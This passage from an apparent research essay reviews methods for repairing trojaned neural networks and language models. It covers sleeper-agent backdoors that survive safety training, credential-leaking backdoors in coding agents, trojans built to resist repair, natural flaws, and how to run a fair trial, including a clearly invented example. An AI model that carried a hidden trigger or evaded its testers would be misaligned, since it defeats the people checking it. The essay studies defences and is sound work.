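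During adversarial training, the researchers provoked unsafe behaviour and then trained the model to stop it. Some models learned to recognise their real trigger more exactly, so they misbehaved less on other prompts while the trojan stayed intact. A tester without the trigger would have mistaken this for progress. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

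Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title, reports that small models gain and lose such trojans almost instantly, and suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. As in the original, ordinary training in helpful and harmless behaviour mostly failed to remove the trojan, but unrelated training to talk like a pirate mostly removed it.

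The post predicts that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too. It argues that the original work left out methods that would have removed the trojan, not that its result was wrong. The post's models differed from Anthropic's in several ways, including having already had safety training, so the prediction is still a guess. A low ASR after pirate training is also the same kind of evidence that misled people about other repairs. A retuning test would show whether the trojan was gone or the new style of speech had only suppressed it.

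Ordinary training by a buyer can also leave a trojan weakened but working. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents (language models that edit and run software) with a trojan that made them leak credentials. Fine-tuning on clean tasks cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger early in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this could be chance because there were only 100 test cases.

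According to *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning works as well as it does partly because conventional trojans in language models often depend on a narrow range of weights, so a modest change in the weights is enough to lose them. However, both Zhao and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues found ways for attackers to make trojans more persistent before release, in one case raising the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

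Persistent trojans are trained to survive repair, just as evasive trojans are trained to avoid detection. A repair method's score on ordinary trojans may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles persistent ones. The four trojans in Min and colleagues' study were all standard, so PAM's good results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who expects it.

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify against an attacker who trained a trojan to keep its weight changes close to those of clean fine-tuning. OrthoPurify still cut the attack success rate to 0%, but only after the defender lowered the threshold from 50 degrees to 20. When the attacker kept the weight changes even closer to those of clean fine-tuning, the trojan stopped working without any repair. These results are encouraging, but the next test should let the attacker adapt to the lower threshold.

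### Repairs with a guarantee

The result of every test so far depends on which triggers the tester tries and how much retraining they do. A proof could cover triggers that nobody has thought of. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can, in some cases, remove a trojan without detecting it, even one of the undetectable kind discussed earlier. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

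The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ (starting again from 0 after $n-1$) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate

$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

in three steps. Each step has about a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error extremely unlikely. The user never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

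A trojaned model is right on nearly all ordinary inputs and wrong on a few that an attacker has chosen. The defender therefore avoids relying on the model's answer to the input in question, $x^*$. If the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, the defender can pick two random points that lie on a line with $x^*$, get the model's outputs there, and extrapolate from them to estimate the correct output at $x^*$. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose the points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. An attacker who has corrupted every answer near $x^*$ gains almost nothing, because the points are usually far away.

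The method extends to polynomials by using more points on the line. For some yes-or-no problems, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, the defender can produce a whole clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of features matter, then uses fresh data to estimate how much each one matters.

These methods guarantee that the defender's answers will be essentially the same whatever the attacker put in the model. The guarantee covers every possible trigger, which no measured ASR can do, but it does not always mean that the trojan is gone. The line method leaves the suspect model unchanged and works around it, so strictly speaking it suppresses the trojan, but with a proof that the suppression holds to within a stated error.

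The proofs require two conditions. First, the suspect model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which a defender can easily check with a random sample. Second, the correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of the other simple types, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known range. This second condition is a property of the problem, so the attacker cannot control it, but the defender generally has to assume it holds.

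The assumption is false for the carmaker, because whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and real photographs are a tiny, unusual subset of all possible pictures. The required accuracy would also be a problem. In the basic linear method, the suspect model's error on most inputs must be smaller than the final error by a factor of 20 times the number of input values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 61,000. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

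In a related theory by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, the attacker chooses the problem but the input is random. Defence is also possible only in some cases under that theory.

Certified methods already usable on image classifiers offer a different guarantee. The main one, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer, which provably does not change if someone alters the input slightly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain why this fails against a trojan in a purchased model. The proof guarantees that the answer stays the same for inputs close to the original, but an attacker can make that answer wrong for all of them. Reese and colleagues mention a version that adds noise during training, but that version is for whoever trains the model, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite work in which poisoned data defeated smoothing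 even when the model was trained honestly.

After several years of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a trojan without damaging the model is an unsolved scientific problem. The programme's repairs could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. For a network like the sign classifier, a retuning test with a clean control can show that a repair left the trojan behind. But a network that passes the test may still respond to a trigger that nobody tried.

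## Whether results on planted trojans carry over to natural flaws

A network can have a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted. Suppose the carmaker trains its own sign classifier on untampered data, but most of the speed-limit photographs happen to show a steel crash barrier behind the sign. The network may learn to treat the barrier as evidence for "speed limit" and misread a stop sign in front of one. The contests scored repairs only on planted trojans, so it is an open question how well their results carry over to natural flaws like this one.

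### What planting a flaw changes

Organisers plant flaws so that they know the right answer and can make many networks to score repairs on. But a planted trojan usually has one exact trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%, partly because organisers discard networks in which it works less often. The natural flaw involving the crash barrier is less exact. A crash barrier might mislead the classifier on 30% of stop signs, and a wooden fence on 10%.

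Organisers can also train one network with the yellow square and another without it, then compare them. With a natural flaw, the carmaker has no clean network for comparison, because a second classifier trained on the same photographs would probably learn the same shortcut.

Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's organisers also made their networks as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, because detectors kept confusing trojans with ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples. That made sense for a detection contest, but it probably left the networks with fewer natural flaws than those a buyer would find elsewhere.

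Everyday objects tend to be weaker triggers, even when someone plants them. In the SaTML 2024 image classifier, patches had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% to 98%, while objects such as a fork or a chair had 18% to 43%. A contest that required an ASR of 95% would have excluded all the objects.

### TrojAI's search for natural trojans

TrojAI's evaluators first looked for natural flaws among the false alarms. They called a clean network a candidate if at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly labelled it trojaned. In nine of the first 12 rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean networks were candidates. The other three rounds had only one or two candidates each.

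The evaluators then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean networks of the same size. In round 4, the six candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training. In round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. Those reviews may encourage shortcuts, but Reese and colleagues point out that the detectors may instead have performed poorly on networks trained on them. With many settings to compare, some would also stand out by chance. The comparison did not show that any candidate had a flaw.

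A more direct test used the traffic-sign networks of round 11. The evaluators used a search similar to trigger inversion to find patches that would make each network misread one kind of sign. They tried several sizes and positions, and ran each search from five random starting points. The patches most like the organisers' triggers covered 5% to 15% of the sign.

These small patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned networks, except that some exceeded an ASR of 80% on trojaned ones. Many of those were rediscoveries of the planted trojan. Where the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the strong patches produced the attacker's target label. Once the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trojan in this way, no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The pattern mattered as well as the size, since small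 patches of random noise or of an unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural flaws exist but are weaker than planted ones, and that they did not distort the contest's scores. This is reasonable for round 11, but that round was poorly suited to studying false alarms because only one of its 108 clean networks was a candidate false alarm. The round's networks had also received adversarial training, which may have kept the patches weak.

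The evaluators' last experiment concerned shortcuts in a classifier of satellite images. Their motivating example was a military base with a football pitch, which a network might mistake for a school. They fine-tuned a network on a collection of over a million images and checked whether its error rate within a class changed with the hour, month, cloud cover or map zone. For each comparison they calculated

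$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in two groups of $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the error rate in both groups together. For military facilities, $S$ was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others. Chance would rarely produce a value beyond 2 or 3 in either direction for a single comparison.

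However, the evaluators tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result. $S$ also grows with the number of images, so it does not measure the size of the difference. The hour itself may not have caused the difference. Satellites may pass over certain countries between 8:00 and 9:00, and the network may recognise bases there more easily. The evaluators assumed that such attributes were independent, and left for future work the question of whether these shortcuts cause false alarms.

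The report's executive summary claims more than these experiments support. It states that networks often develop exploitable shortcuts and that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix such flaws. In the experiments, researchers found exploitable patches and uneven error rates but did not repair any natural flaws.

The evidence on language models is thinner still. "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models" examines only planted trojans. The evaluators measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word as it writes the next. They tested two versions of Gemma 2, one trained to answer condescendingly when a prompt contained "thick" and the other when it contained "seriously", using five prompts for each word. Each version gave its own trigger more attention than the clean model or the other trojaned model did. The evaluators also found high attention to the trigger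 in a trojaned Llama 2 model. The chapter's claim that natural trojans are generally harder to detect is a conjecture, since the evaluators did not study any.

### Flaws in networks that people had already published

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found stronger natural flaws in networks not prepared for a contest. For *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, they downloaded 56 ordinary networks and searched them for counterparts to 20 published attacks. They counted a weakness as a natural backdoor if a fixed way of altering the input made the network give a chosen wrong answer for most inputs, while a person would still see the original class.

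They found 315 natural flaws, with at least one in every network. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer for 94% of 50,000 test photographs. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a film review classifier label 90% of positive reviews as negative. Three existing trojan scanners found 24, 53 and 65 of the flaws, all of them patches.

The strength of the flaws depended on the type of trigger. Averaged over 20 small-image classifiers, the best patch found for each network had an ASR of 88%, while subtle warping of the picture had an ASR of only 32%. Replacing half of the picture with half of another had an ASR of almost 100%, but it is doubtful whether this should count as a flaw, because "aeroplane" is a defensible answer when half of the picture shows an aeroplane.

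Two differences may explain why Tao and colleagues' average of 88% is above TrojAI's ceiling of 80%. They reported the best result over several target classes, and TrojAI's networks had been hardened against adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues' own test of adversarially trained networks suggests that hardening helps only with a loss of clean accuracy. After mild adversarial training, patches within the size limit still worked more than 70% of the time. After the strongest version, the search needed a patch larger than the limit, but clean accuracy had fallen from 76% to 56%.

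These flaws seem to come from the training data. That is the best reply to a sceptic who might call them all adversarial examples because a search program designed most of the triggers. Tao and colleagues built triggers on three networks and tried them on others trained on the same pictures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, even on different architectures. Changing the training settings made less difference. This fits the crash-barrier story, although it does not show what in the data was responsible.

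Language models for computer code have similar flaws. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found them across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. They too traced the flaws partly to biased data, such as a variable name that appears mostly in faulty programs. These flaws were weaker than planted ones, but inside the model, inputs with a natural trigger were hard to separate from ordinary inputs, so repairs that rely on finding something unusual may miss these flaws.

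### Attempts to repair natural flaws

Tao and colleagues tried three standard repairs (fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and NAD) and report that these hardly removed the natural flaws. Fine-pruning, for example, removes neurons that are idle on ordinary pictures, but a natural flaw probably uses neurons that such pictures activate all the time.

Hardening worked better. This method repeatedly searches for triggers that fool the network and trains it to classify pictures with those triggers correctly. Tao and colleagues hardened one classifier against patches and, separately, against changes of style that affect the whole picture. They then searched each hardened network again for flaws of every type:

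| | Original network | Hardened against patches | Hardened against style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| ASR, fixed patch | 95% | 27% | 82% |
| ASR, patch that varies in place and pattern | 75% | 11% | 53% |
| ASR, pixels chosen for each picture | 21% | 10% | 13% |
| ASR, half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, colour filter | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| ASR, sunrise style | 90% | 73% | 36% |

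Each version of hardening mostly fixed the kind of flaw it had trained on. The claim by Tao and colleagues that hardening can remove the flaws they studied is too strong, since a fresh patch still worked 27% of the time and neither version helped against the half-pictures. They were right to search again after the repair, because a natural flaw has no original trigger to rerun. But searching again makes a low ASR harder to interpret, since 0% may mean that the flaw is gone or that the search failed.

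Unlearning recovered triggers has also had some success. Chen and colleagues found that it was effective at reducing the natural flaws they had detected in code models, while the other defences they tested gave inconsistent results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, take the same approach to image classifiers and report that it works well against natural flaws in networks without planted trojans. But any repair of this kind should do well on the triggers used in its training, so the carmaker would also want to know whether a new search could find others.

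The repairs that made progress targeted a diagnosed flaw, or at least a known type of flaw, while blind repairs did little. This evidence comes from only a few studies, and the diagnosed repairs had the advantage of being scored on flaws that somebody had already found.

Despite its title, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) does not belong with this evidence, because its flaws were planted, using everyday objects as triggers. The researchers searched public photo collections for objects that often appear beside others, such as jeans or chairs, and changed the labels of the pictures that contained them. The triggers worked on about 68% of triggered pictures, compared with 0% in networks trained on the original labels.

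Their results help separate the effect of a natural trigger from the effect of a natural origin. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in only 16% of cases. Another defence flagged about 65% of the poisoned pictures, but deleting the flagged pictures and retraining cut the trigger's success by only 4% on average. Presumably, the third it missed was enough to plant the trojan again. Some of the difficulty with natural flaws may therefore come from their everyday triggers, and contests could test this by planting more trojans with such triggers.

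### Whether planted trojans are easier to repair

The main reason to expect planted trojans to be easier to repair is that they are added to a task the network could learn without them, as the rule about the yellow square was. The repairer can hope to remove the added rule and leave the rest, as OrthoPurify tries to do by deleting unusual directions from the weight changes. The crash barrier, by contrast, helped predict the label in the carmaker's photographs, so the network learned to use it as part of the task. Removing the network's reliance on it may reduce accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs.

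Blind retraining could also teach a natural flaw again. If the carmaker retrains on more photographs from the same source, most of the new speed-limit signs will have crash barriers behind them too. By contrast, retraining can weaken a planted trojan because the clean photographs contain no yellow squares labelled "speed limit". Nobody in these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence that natural flaws come from the data and the poor results of fine-pruning and NAD, which both fine-tune on clean data.

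A planted trojan, on the other hand, comes from an attacker, who can choose a trigger that the buyer will never think of, spread the trojan over many neurons, and train it to survive the buyer's usual repair. Nobody designs a natural flaw to resist repair. It may also show up in ordinary testing, because real roads have crash barriers but few stop signs with yellow squares on them. Once the carmaker notices the pattern, it can photograph stop signs in front of barriers and add the photos to the training set. This would be a diagnosed repair that doesn't need trigger inversion.

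These arguments apply to different kinds of planted trojans. The contest networks mostly contained standard trojans, which are separable and which nobody had adapted to the repair being scored. I therefore expect contest scores to overstate how well blind repairs work on natural flaws, and the results of Tao and colleagues suggest the same. I am less sure about diagnosed repairs, because their success depends heavily on whether anyone finds the flaw.

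### Which results could carry over

The side effects of a blind repair are the results most likely to carry over. Pruning a fixed share of the weights, or retraining for an hour at a fixed learning rate, is the same operation whatever is wrong with the network. In TrojAI's June 2024 round, weight pruning left clean networks 51% accurate. A network with a natural flaw would probably lose about as much accuracy if its architecture, task and supply of clean data were similar and the repair settings were the same.

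Even then, overall accuracy can hide the damage that matters. A repair might lower accuracy by two percentage points on average but by twenty on speed-limit signs beside motorways, if the network relied on the barrier to recognise those signs. The side effects of a diagnosed repair are even harder to predict, because what the repair changes depends on the flaw. Unlearning a yellow square should do little harm to a sign classifier, but unlearning a feature it uses routinely could do much more.

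A repair method's success rate on planted trojans can't be assumed to hold for natural flaws without a test. A fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 2% on planted squares depends on how the squares got into the network, and a natural flaw arises differently. The carmaker also can't use the contest's target for a successful repair, which is that the repaired network does no worse on triggered inputs than a clean twin. For the crash barrier, the nearest substitute for that twin is a network trained on photographs in which barriers appear equally often behind every kind of sign, and someone would have to collect those photographs first.

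## How to run a fair trial of a diagnosed repair against blind retraining

Suppose a firm offers to find the trigger in the carmaker's sign classifier and train the classifier to ignore it, and claims this works better than retraining on clean photographs. To test that claim, the carmaker needs a trial that separates the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of everything else in the repair. One trial can combine most of the checks described so far if the organisers run them in the right order.

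### Fixing the claim and separating the teams

The organisers should first write down the maximum acceptable attack success rate (ASR) and loss of accuracy, which networks and trojans the repair is claimed to work on, and what the attacker knows about the repair. Otherwise, someone can look at the results and then pick the measure on which the repair did best.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, compared two ways of retraining language-model agents that asked needless questions. They decided beforehand that a successful treatment had to cut a simulated supervisor's workload by at least 50%. For one model and treatment, three repetitions cut it by 28%, 49.5% and 72%. If they had set the threshold afterwards, they could easily have chosen 45%, which the second repetition would have met. But they kept the thresholds in their own notes, so readers cannot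 check that they were set in advance. The organisers of a trial could lodge their thresholds with an outsider before it starts.

Separate teams should then plant the trojans, diagnose them, repair the networks and score the results. The planters give the networks to the diagnosis team and the triggers only to the scorers. The repairers receive each network with a written diagnosis, but only after they have finished their method, so that they cannot choose, even unintentionally, settings that suit a recipe they know. The Anti-BAD Challenge kept planting and repair apart in a similar way. Under its *Competition Rules*, the top three teams also had to hand over their code and a detailed report.

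### Choosing the networks

Repairers can practise on networks from some insertion procedures, but the trial should use others. If the organisers test repairs only on new networks from familiar procedures, a repair fitted to one procedure can pass, as many detectors did. The procedures should differ in more than their triggers. Some planters might train a network from scratch on poisoned data, while others fine-tune a finished network or edit its weights directly. NYU's 2020 contest listed generalisation to other types of attack among its criteria.

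Some of the trojans should be weak, with an attack success rate of perhaps 40%, because a repair that works only on strong trojans would otherwise pass. The organisers should also mix in clean networks without labelling them, to measure side effects and to see whether the diagnosis team reports triggers that don't exist.

Testing any claim about natural flaws requires separate networks, such as sign classifiers trained on too many photographs with crash barriers. The scorers have to search these networks for working triggers before and after the repair, using a search program that the repairers haven't seen. They should report these results separately from those for planted trojans, because successes on planted trojans could hide failures on natural flaws.

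### How much evidence each procedure provides

If a repair meets its ASR limit on all of 1,000 networks from one insertion procedure, that is excellent evidence about the next network from the same procedure. But the carmaker wants to know about a contractor who probably used a different procedure, and for that question the 1,000 networks count as a sample of one because they all came from the same procedure.

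To see how much a larger sample helps, let $p$ be the share of all procedures on which the repair fails, and suppose the organisers draw $n$ procedures independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

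For $n = 20$, this gives $p = 1 - 0.861$, or about 14%. A repair that never failed in 20 procedures could still fail on about one in seven. With one procedure the bound is 95%, so one success provides almost no information. A 5% bound takes 59 procedures without a failure, and a 1% bound takes 299.

A standard formula from survey sampling shows why extra networks from the same procedure add so little. If a trial has $k$ procedures with $m$ networks each, it is worth about as much as

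$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent networks, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two networks from the same procedure. If $\rho$ is 0.5, then 1,000 networks from one procedure are worth about two independent ones. Spreading them over 20 procedures raises that to 39. But 20 procedures with only three networks each are already worth 30, at a fraction of the cost.

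The bound also depends on what the organisers sample from. If they list 100 recipes and draw 20 at random, the 14% applies to recipes like those on the list. Twenty variations on one attack from the same software library would not count as 20 independent procedures. A real attacker looks for a recipe that survives the repair rather than drawing one at random, so the trial needs a second round.

### The treatments to compare

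Each network should go through every treatment, starting from a fresh copy each time:

| Treatment | What comparing it with the diagnosed repair shows |
|---|---|
| None | The total effect of the repair |
| Blind retraining on clean data | Whether diagnosis and repair together achieve more than ordinary training |
| Another blind repair, such as distillation or weight averaging | Whether the diagnosed repair merely beat a weak rival |
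| The same repair with a deliberately wrong diagnosis | Whether it mattered that the diagnosis was right |

A diagnosis deserves credit only if the repair works better with the right diagnosis than with the wrong one, and also better than blind retraining. If the repair beats blind retraining but works equally well with either diagnosis, the repair method is good and the carmaker can stop paying for the diagnosis. If the repair works better with the right diagnosis than with the wrong one but doesn't beat blind retraining, the diagnosis contains information, but the carmaker can do just as well with blind retraining.

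These comparisons are fair only if every treatment gets the same clean data, computing time and tuning effort. Time spent searching for a trigger counts as part of the diagnosed repair, so the blind retrainers should get as many hours to try different learning rates. Everyone should choose their settings on the practice procedures and not change them afterward. The Anti-BAD Challenge enforced a rough version of this in its test phase by limiting entrants to 24 hours on one graphics processor and five submissions per track.

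Scorers can also give the repairers the planters' true trigger in a separate run. If the repair works with the true trigger but fails with the firm's diagnosis, the diagnosis caused the failure. Scorers should also measure a clean twin of each trojaned network for comparison.

### Choosing the wrong diagnosis

A repair aimed at the wrong place often succeeds. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied edits that make a language model more truthful. A standard method had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where the model represents truthfulness. With a simple edit, changing those 16 heads worked far better than changing random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random sets often worked just as well as the original 16, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the whole model.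 They then tried 24 randomly chosen single heads, and five were as effective.

A successful edit at the diagnosed heads was therefore no evidence that the diagnosis was right. The experiment also shows that a repair based on the wrong diagnosis needs as much tuning as one based on the right diagnosis, since otherwise it may perform worse only because it was tuned less.

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of control for OrthoPurify, the repair that deletes suspicious directions from a model's weight changes. Besides deleting directions at random, they tried deleting the same number of directions that the diagnosis had marked as least suspicious, meaning those closest to clean fine-tuning. For four of the six trojans, this left an ASR of between 4% and 93%, compared with 0% after deleting the suspicious directions. For the other two, the ASR was 0% either way, but deleting the least suspicious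 directions did more damage to the model. It lowered a standard score for caption quality to 110 and 116, compared with 126 and 125 after deleting the suspicious ones. Someone who saw only the repair's ASR for those two trojans would have wrongly credited the diagnosis with removing them.

Random targets can be too easy to beat. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes deleting one fitted direction from a language model's activations to stop its answers from derailing, a behaviour nobody had planted. In two sets of 50 answers, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers. This is good evidence that the fitted direction matters, but a competing diagnosis would target a plausible direction rather than a random one.

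For the sign classifier, the scorers could swap diagnoses between networks, so that the repairers receive two copies of each network, each paired with a different trigger, and don't know which trigger is right. A stricter version uses a false diagnosis that fools the network but isn't the planted trigger, like the grey smudge from the earlier example. Mistaking such an input for the planted trigger is the error a diagnosis team is most likely to make.

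A repair may succeed even if it targets the wrong trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a language model to ignore one trojan can remove others as well. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) turns a similar effect into a repair much like Locphylax. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), planting a second, known trojan erased about 56% of the originals in 115 experiments, and unlearning the second one removed almost all the rest. These results are good for defenders, but they also mean that a firm could name the wrong trigger, remove the trojan anyway and believe its diagnosis was right.

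### What to report

The scorers should report ASR, poisoned accuracy, clean accuracy, the accuracy of clean networks after treatment, and ASR after a retuning test as separate numbers, because a combined score can hide a failure on one of them.

Scorers should break clean accuracy down further, by class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of a 100-class image classifier that cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. Yet in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. When all classes are equally common, a 25-point loss in one of 100 classes lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains elsewhere easily hide. The damage was not confined to the attacker's target class, so a tester can't check that class alone. For a sign classifier, the scorers should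 report the largest loss for any kind of sign.

They should also repeat each repair several times and show the results for each procedure, not only the average.

### A second round against informed planters

In the first round, the planters do not know the repair method. In the second, they get its full description and build trojans against it, which must meet the same minimum attack success rate and clean accuracy. The second round catches repairs that work only because nobody has tried to defeat them.

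The repairers may respond once. The organisers show them networks from half of the new procedures, keep the other half sealed, and score the revised repair on the sealed half. Without the sealed half, the repairers could fit their method to the new trojans. Scorers should report results from before and after the response, because whoever moves last has an advantage, as the 2022 evasion rounds showed.

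### An invented trial

The following trial and all its numbers are invented. The firm's repair searches for a trigger and trains the sign classifier to ignore it. The organisers draw 20 insertion procedures at random from a list of 100, and the planters use each one to make ten networks. Four of the procedures produce weak trojans. The organisers add 40 clean networks and 12 networks with natural flaws. The table shows averages over the 20 procedures, except for the column on clean networks.

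| Treatment | ASR | Poisoned accuracy | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of clean networks after treatment | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 12% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Blind retraining | 30% | 64% | 94% | 94% | 84% |
| Distillation | 25% | 68% | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| Repair with a wrong diagnosis | 18% | 76% | 94% | 94% | 66% |
| Repair with the firm's diagnosis | 6% | 89% | 94% | 95% | 38% |
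| Clean twin, untreated | 1% | 95% | 96% | – | 4% |

The firm's repair cut the ASR by 80 percentage points, and the firm could truthfully advertise that figure. But the same repair with a wrong diagnosis cut it by 68 points, so the diagnosis contributed about 12. That is still a real benefit. The firm's diagnosis gave a lower ASR than the wrong one in 16 of the 20 procedures, and a lower ASR than blind retraining in 18. If two treatments were equally good, the chance that a given one would have the lower ASR in 15 or more of 20 procedures is only about 2%.

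| Claim | Limit fixed beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis helps | Lower ASR than both the wrong diagnosis and blind retraining, each in at least 15 of 20 procedures | 16 and 18 | Supported |
| The repair does little damage | Accuracy falls by at most 2 points overall and 10 for any kind of sign | 2 and 7 | Supported |
| It works across procedures | At 95% confidence, ASR exceeds 10% in fewer than 15% of procedures | Exceeded in 2 of 20, so the true rate could be 28% | Not supported |
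| It removes the trojan | ASR after retuning within 5 points of the clean twin | 38% against 4% | Not supported |
| It fixes natural flaws | Strongest trigger found in a new search loses at least half its ASR | From 44% to 35% | Not supported |
| It withstands informed planters | Average ASR below 10% | 52%, then 21% after one response | Not supported |

The average ASR was 6%, but it was about 2% in 18 procedures and about 42% in the other two, which used colour filters as triggers. The diagnosis team had reported a small patch as the trigger in both. When the repairers received the planters' true triggers, the ASR fell to 5%, so the firm should improve its search before it changes its repair.

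The firm might want to claim only that its repair works on patches, since it met the limit in all 14 patch procedures. That claim is reasonable for the next trial, but the organisers should not count it as a success in this one, because the firm chose it after seeing the results. Even with no failures in 14 procedures, the true failure rate could also be as high as 19%.

The carmaker could reasonably buy this repair for a classifier it knows is trojaned and can't replace. But it should not treat the repaired classifier as clean or fine-tune it on data from the same contractor.

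### Published comparisons of targeted and blind repair

No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 that this question turns on follows the whole protocol, but several meet parts of it:

| Trial | Blind retraining | Wrong diagnosis | Separate planters | Retuning test | Informed planters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, without a clean control | Yes, from the same team |
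| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Zavattari and colleagues | Partly | No | Nobody planted the flaw | No | No |
| Anti-BAD Challenge | No, weight averaging instead | No | Yes | No | No |

Yang and colleagues come closest to a fair trial. Their blind retraining used 1,000 clean examples and about 25 minutes per model, while OrthoPurify used 64 examples and 46 seconds, so OrthoPurify had no advantage in data or computing time. On one image-captioning model, retraining left an ASR above 83% for five of six trojans. But they used fixed training settings, which anyone tuning the retraining would have rejected for one trojan in another model, where they cut the question-answering score from 84 to 9.

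The OrthoPurify experiments also left out an obvious blind baseline. OrthoPurify requires the original public model, so a defender could discard the suspect changes and fine-tune that model on the 1,000 clean examples. The result might perform slightly worse on ordinary inputs, but it would contain nothing from the attacker.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested a repair for trojaned language models when the defender already knows the trigger. NEEDLE compares a model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction associated with the trojan. It then edits the weights so that they no longer add anything along that direction, while protecting four directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Averaged over six trojans in each of two models, the attack success rate was 2% and 5% after NEEDLE, compared with 69% and 65% after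 blind retraining on 100 clean examples. Retraining on the same 100 examples with the trigger inserted left it at 29% in one model and 30% in the other.

The two kinds of retraining differed only in whether the trigger was present, so the result is fairly good evidence that knowing the trigger helped. A third version with a different phrase inserted would have shown whether the phrase had to be the actual trigger.

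NEEDLE's advantage over retraining with the trigger is harder to interpret. It comes entirely from four trojans that insert a secret key into computer code. On these, retraining left an average ASR of 88% and NEEDLE left 0%. On the other eight, retraining left 0.4% and NEEDLE left 5%. The code trojans fire only when a prompt asks for code. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's direction for these trojans, but retrained on general instructions for every trojan. The retrained models may therefore have had little chance to learn the right behaviour, and NEEDLE's advantage may be due more to the data than to the methods.

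Reporting separate numbers also matters. On the four trojans that made the models refuse ordinary requests, retraining with the trigger increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points, while NEEDLE increased them by 2 to 9. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test natural flaws, trojans designed to evade their method, or whether a model could relearn a trojan after repair.

The needless questions that Zavattari and colleagues studied in models are a useful counterexample because nobody planted them. The researchers first found the layers that determine whether each of five models asks a question or acts. Changing the activations at one such layer turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. They then trained each model on the same corrected examples in two ways, changing either only the layers around that one or all the layers. Training only the nearby layers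 met every limit in 4 of 13 runs, and training all the layers did so in 9.

The results depended heavily on the model. In one, targeted training passed all three times, while training all layers failed all three times because the model stopped producing some necessary questions. In another, targeted training resulted in a model that never produced any questions. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which version would do better, and both failed on new models.

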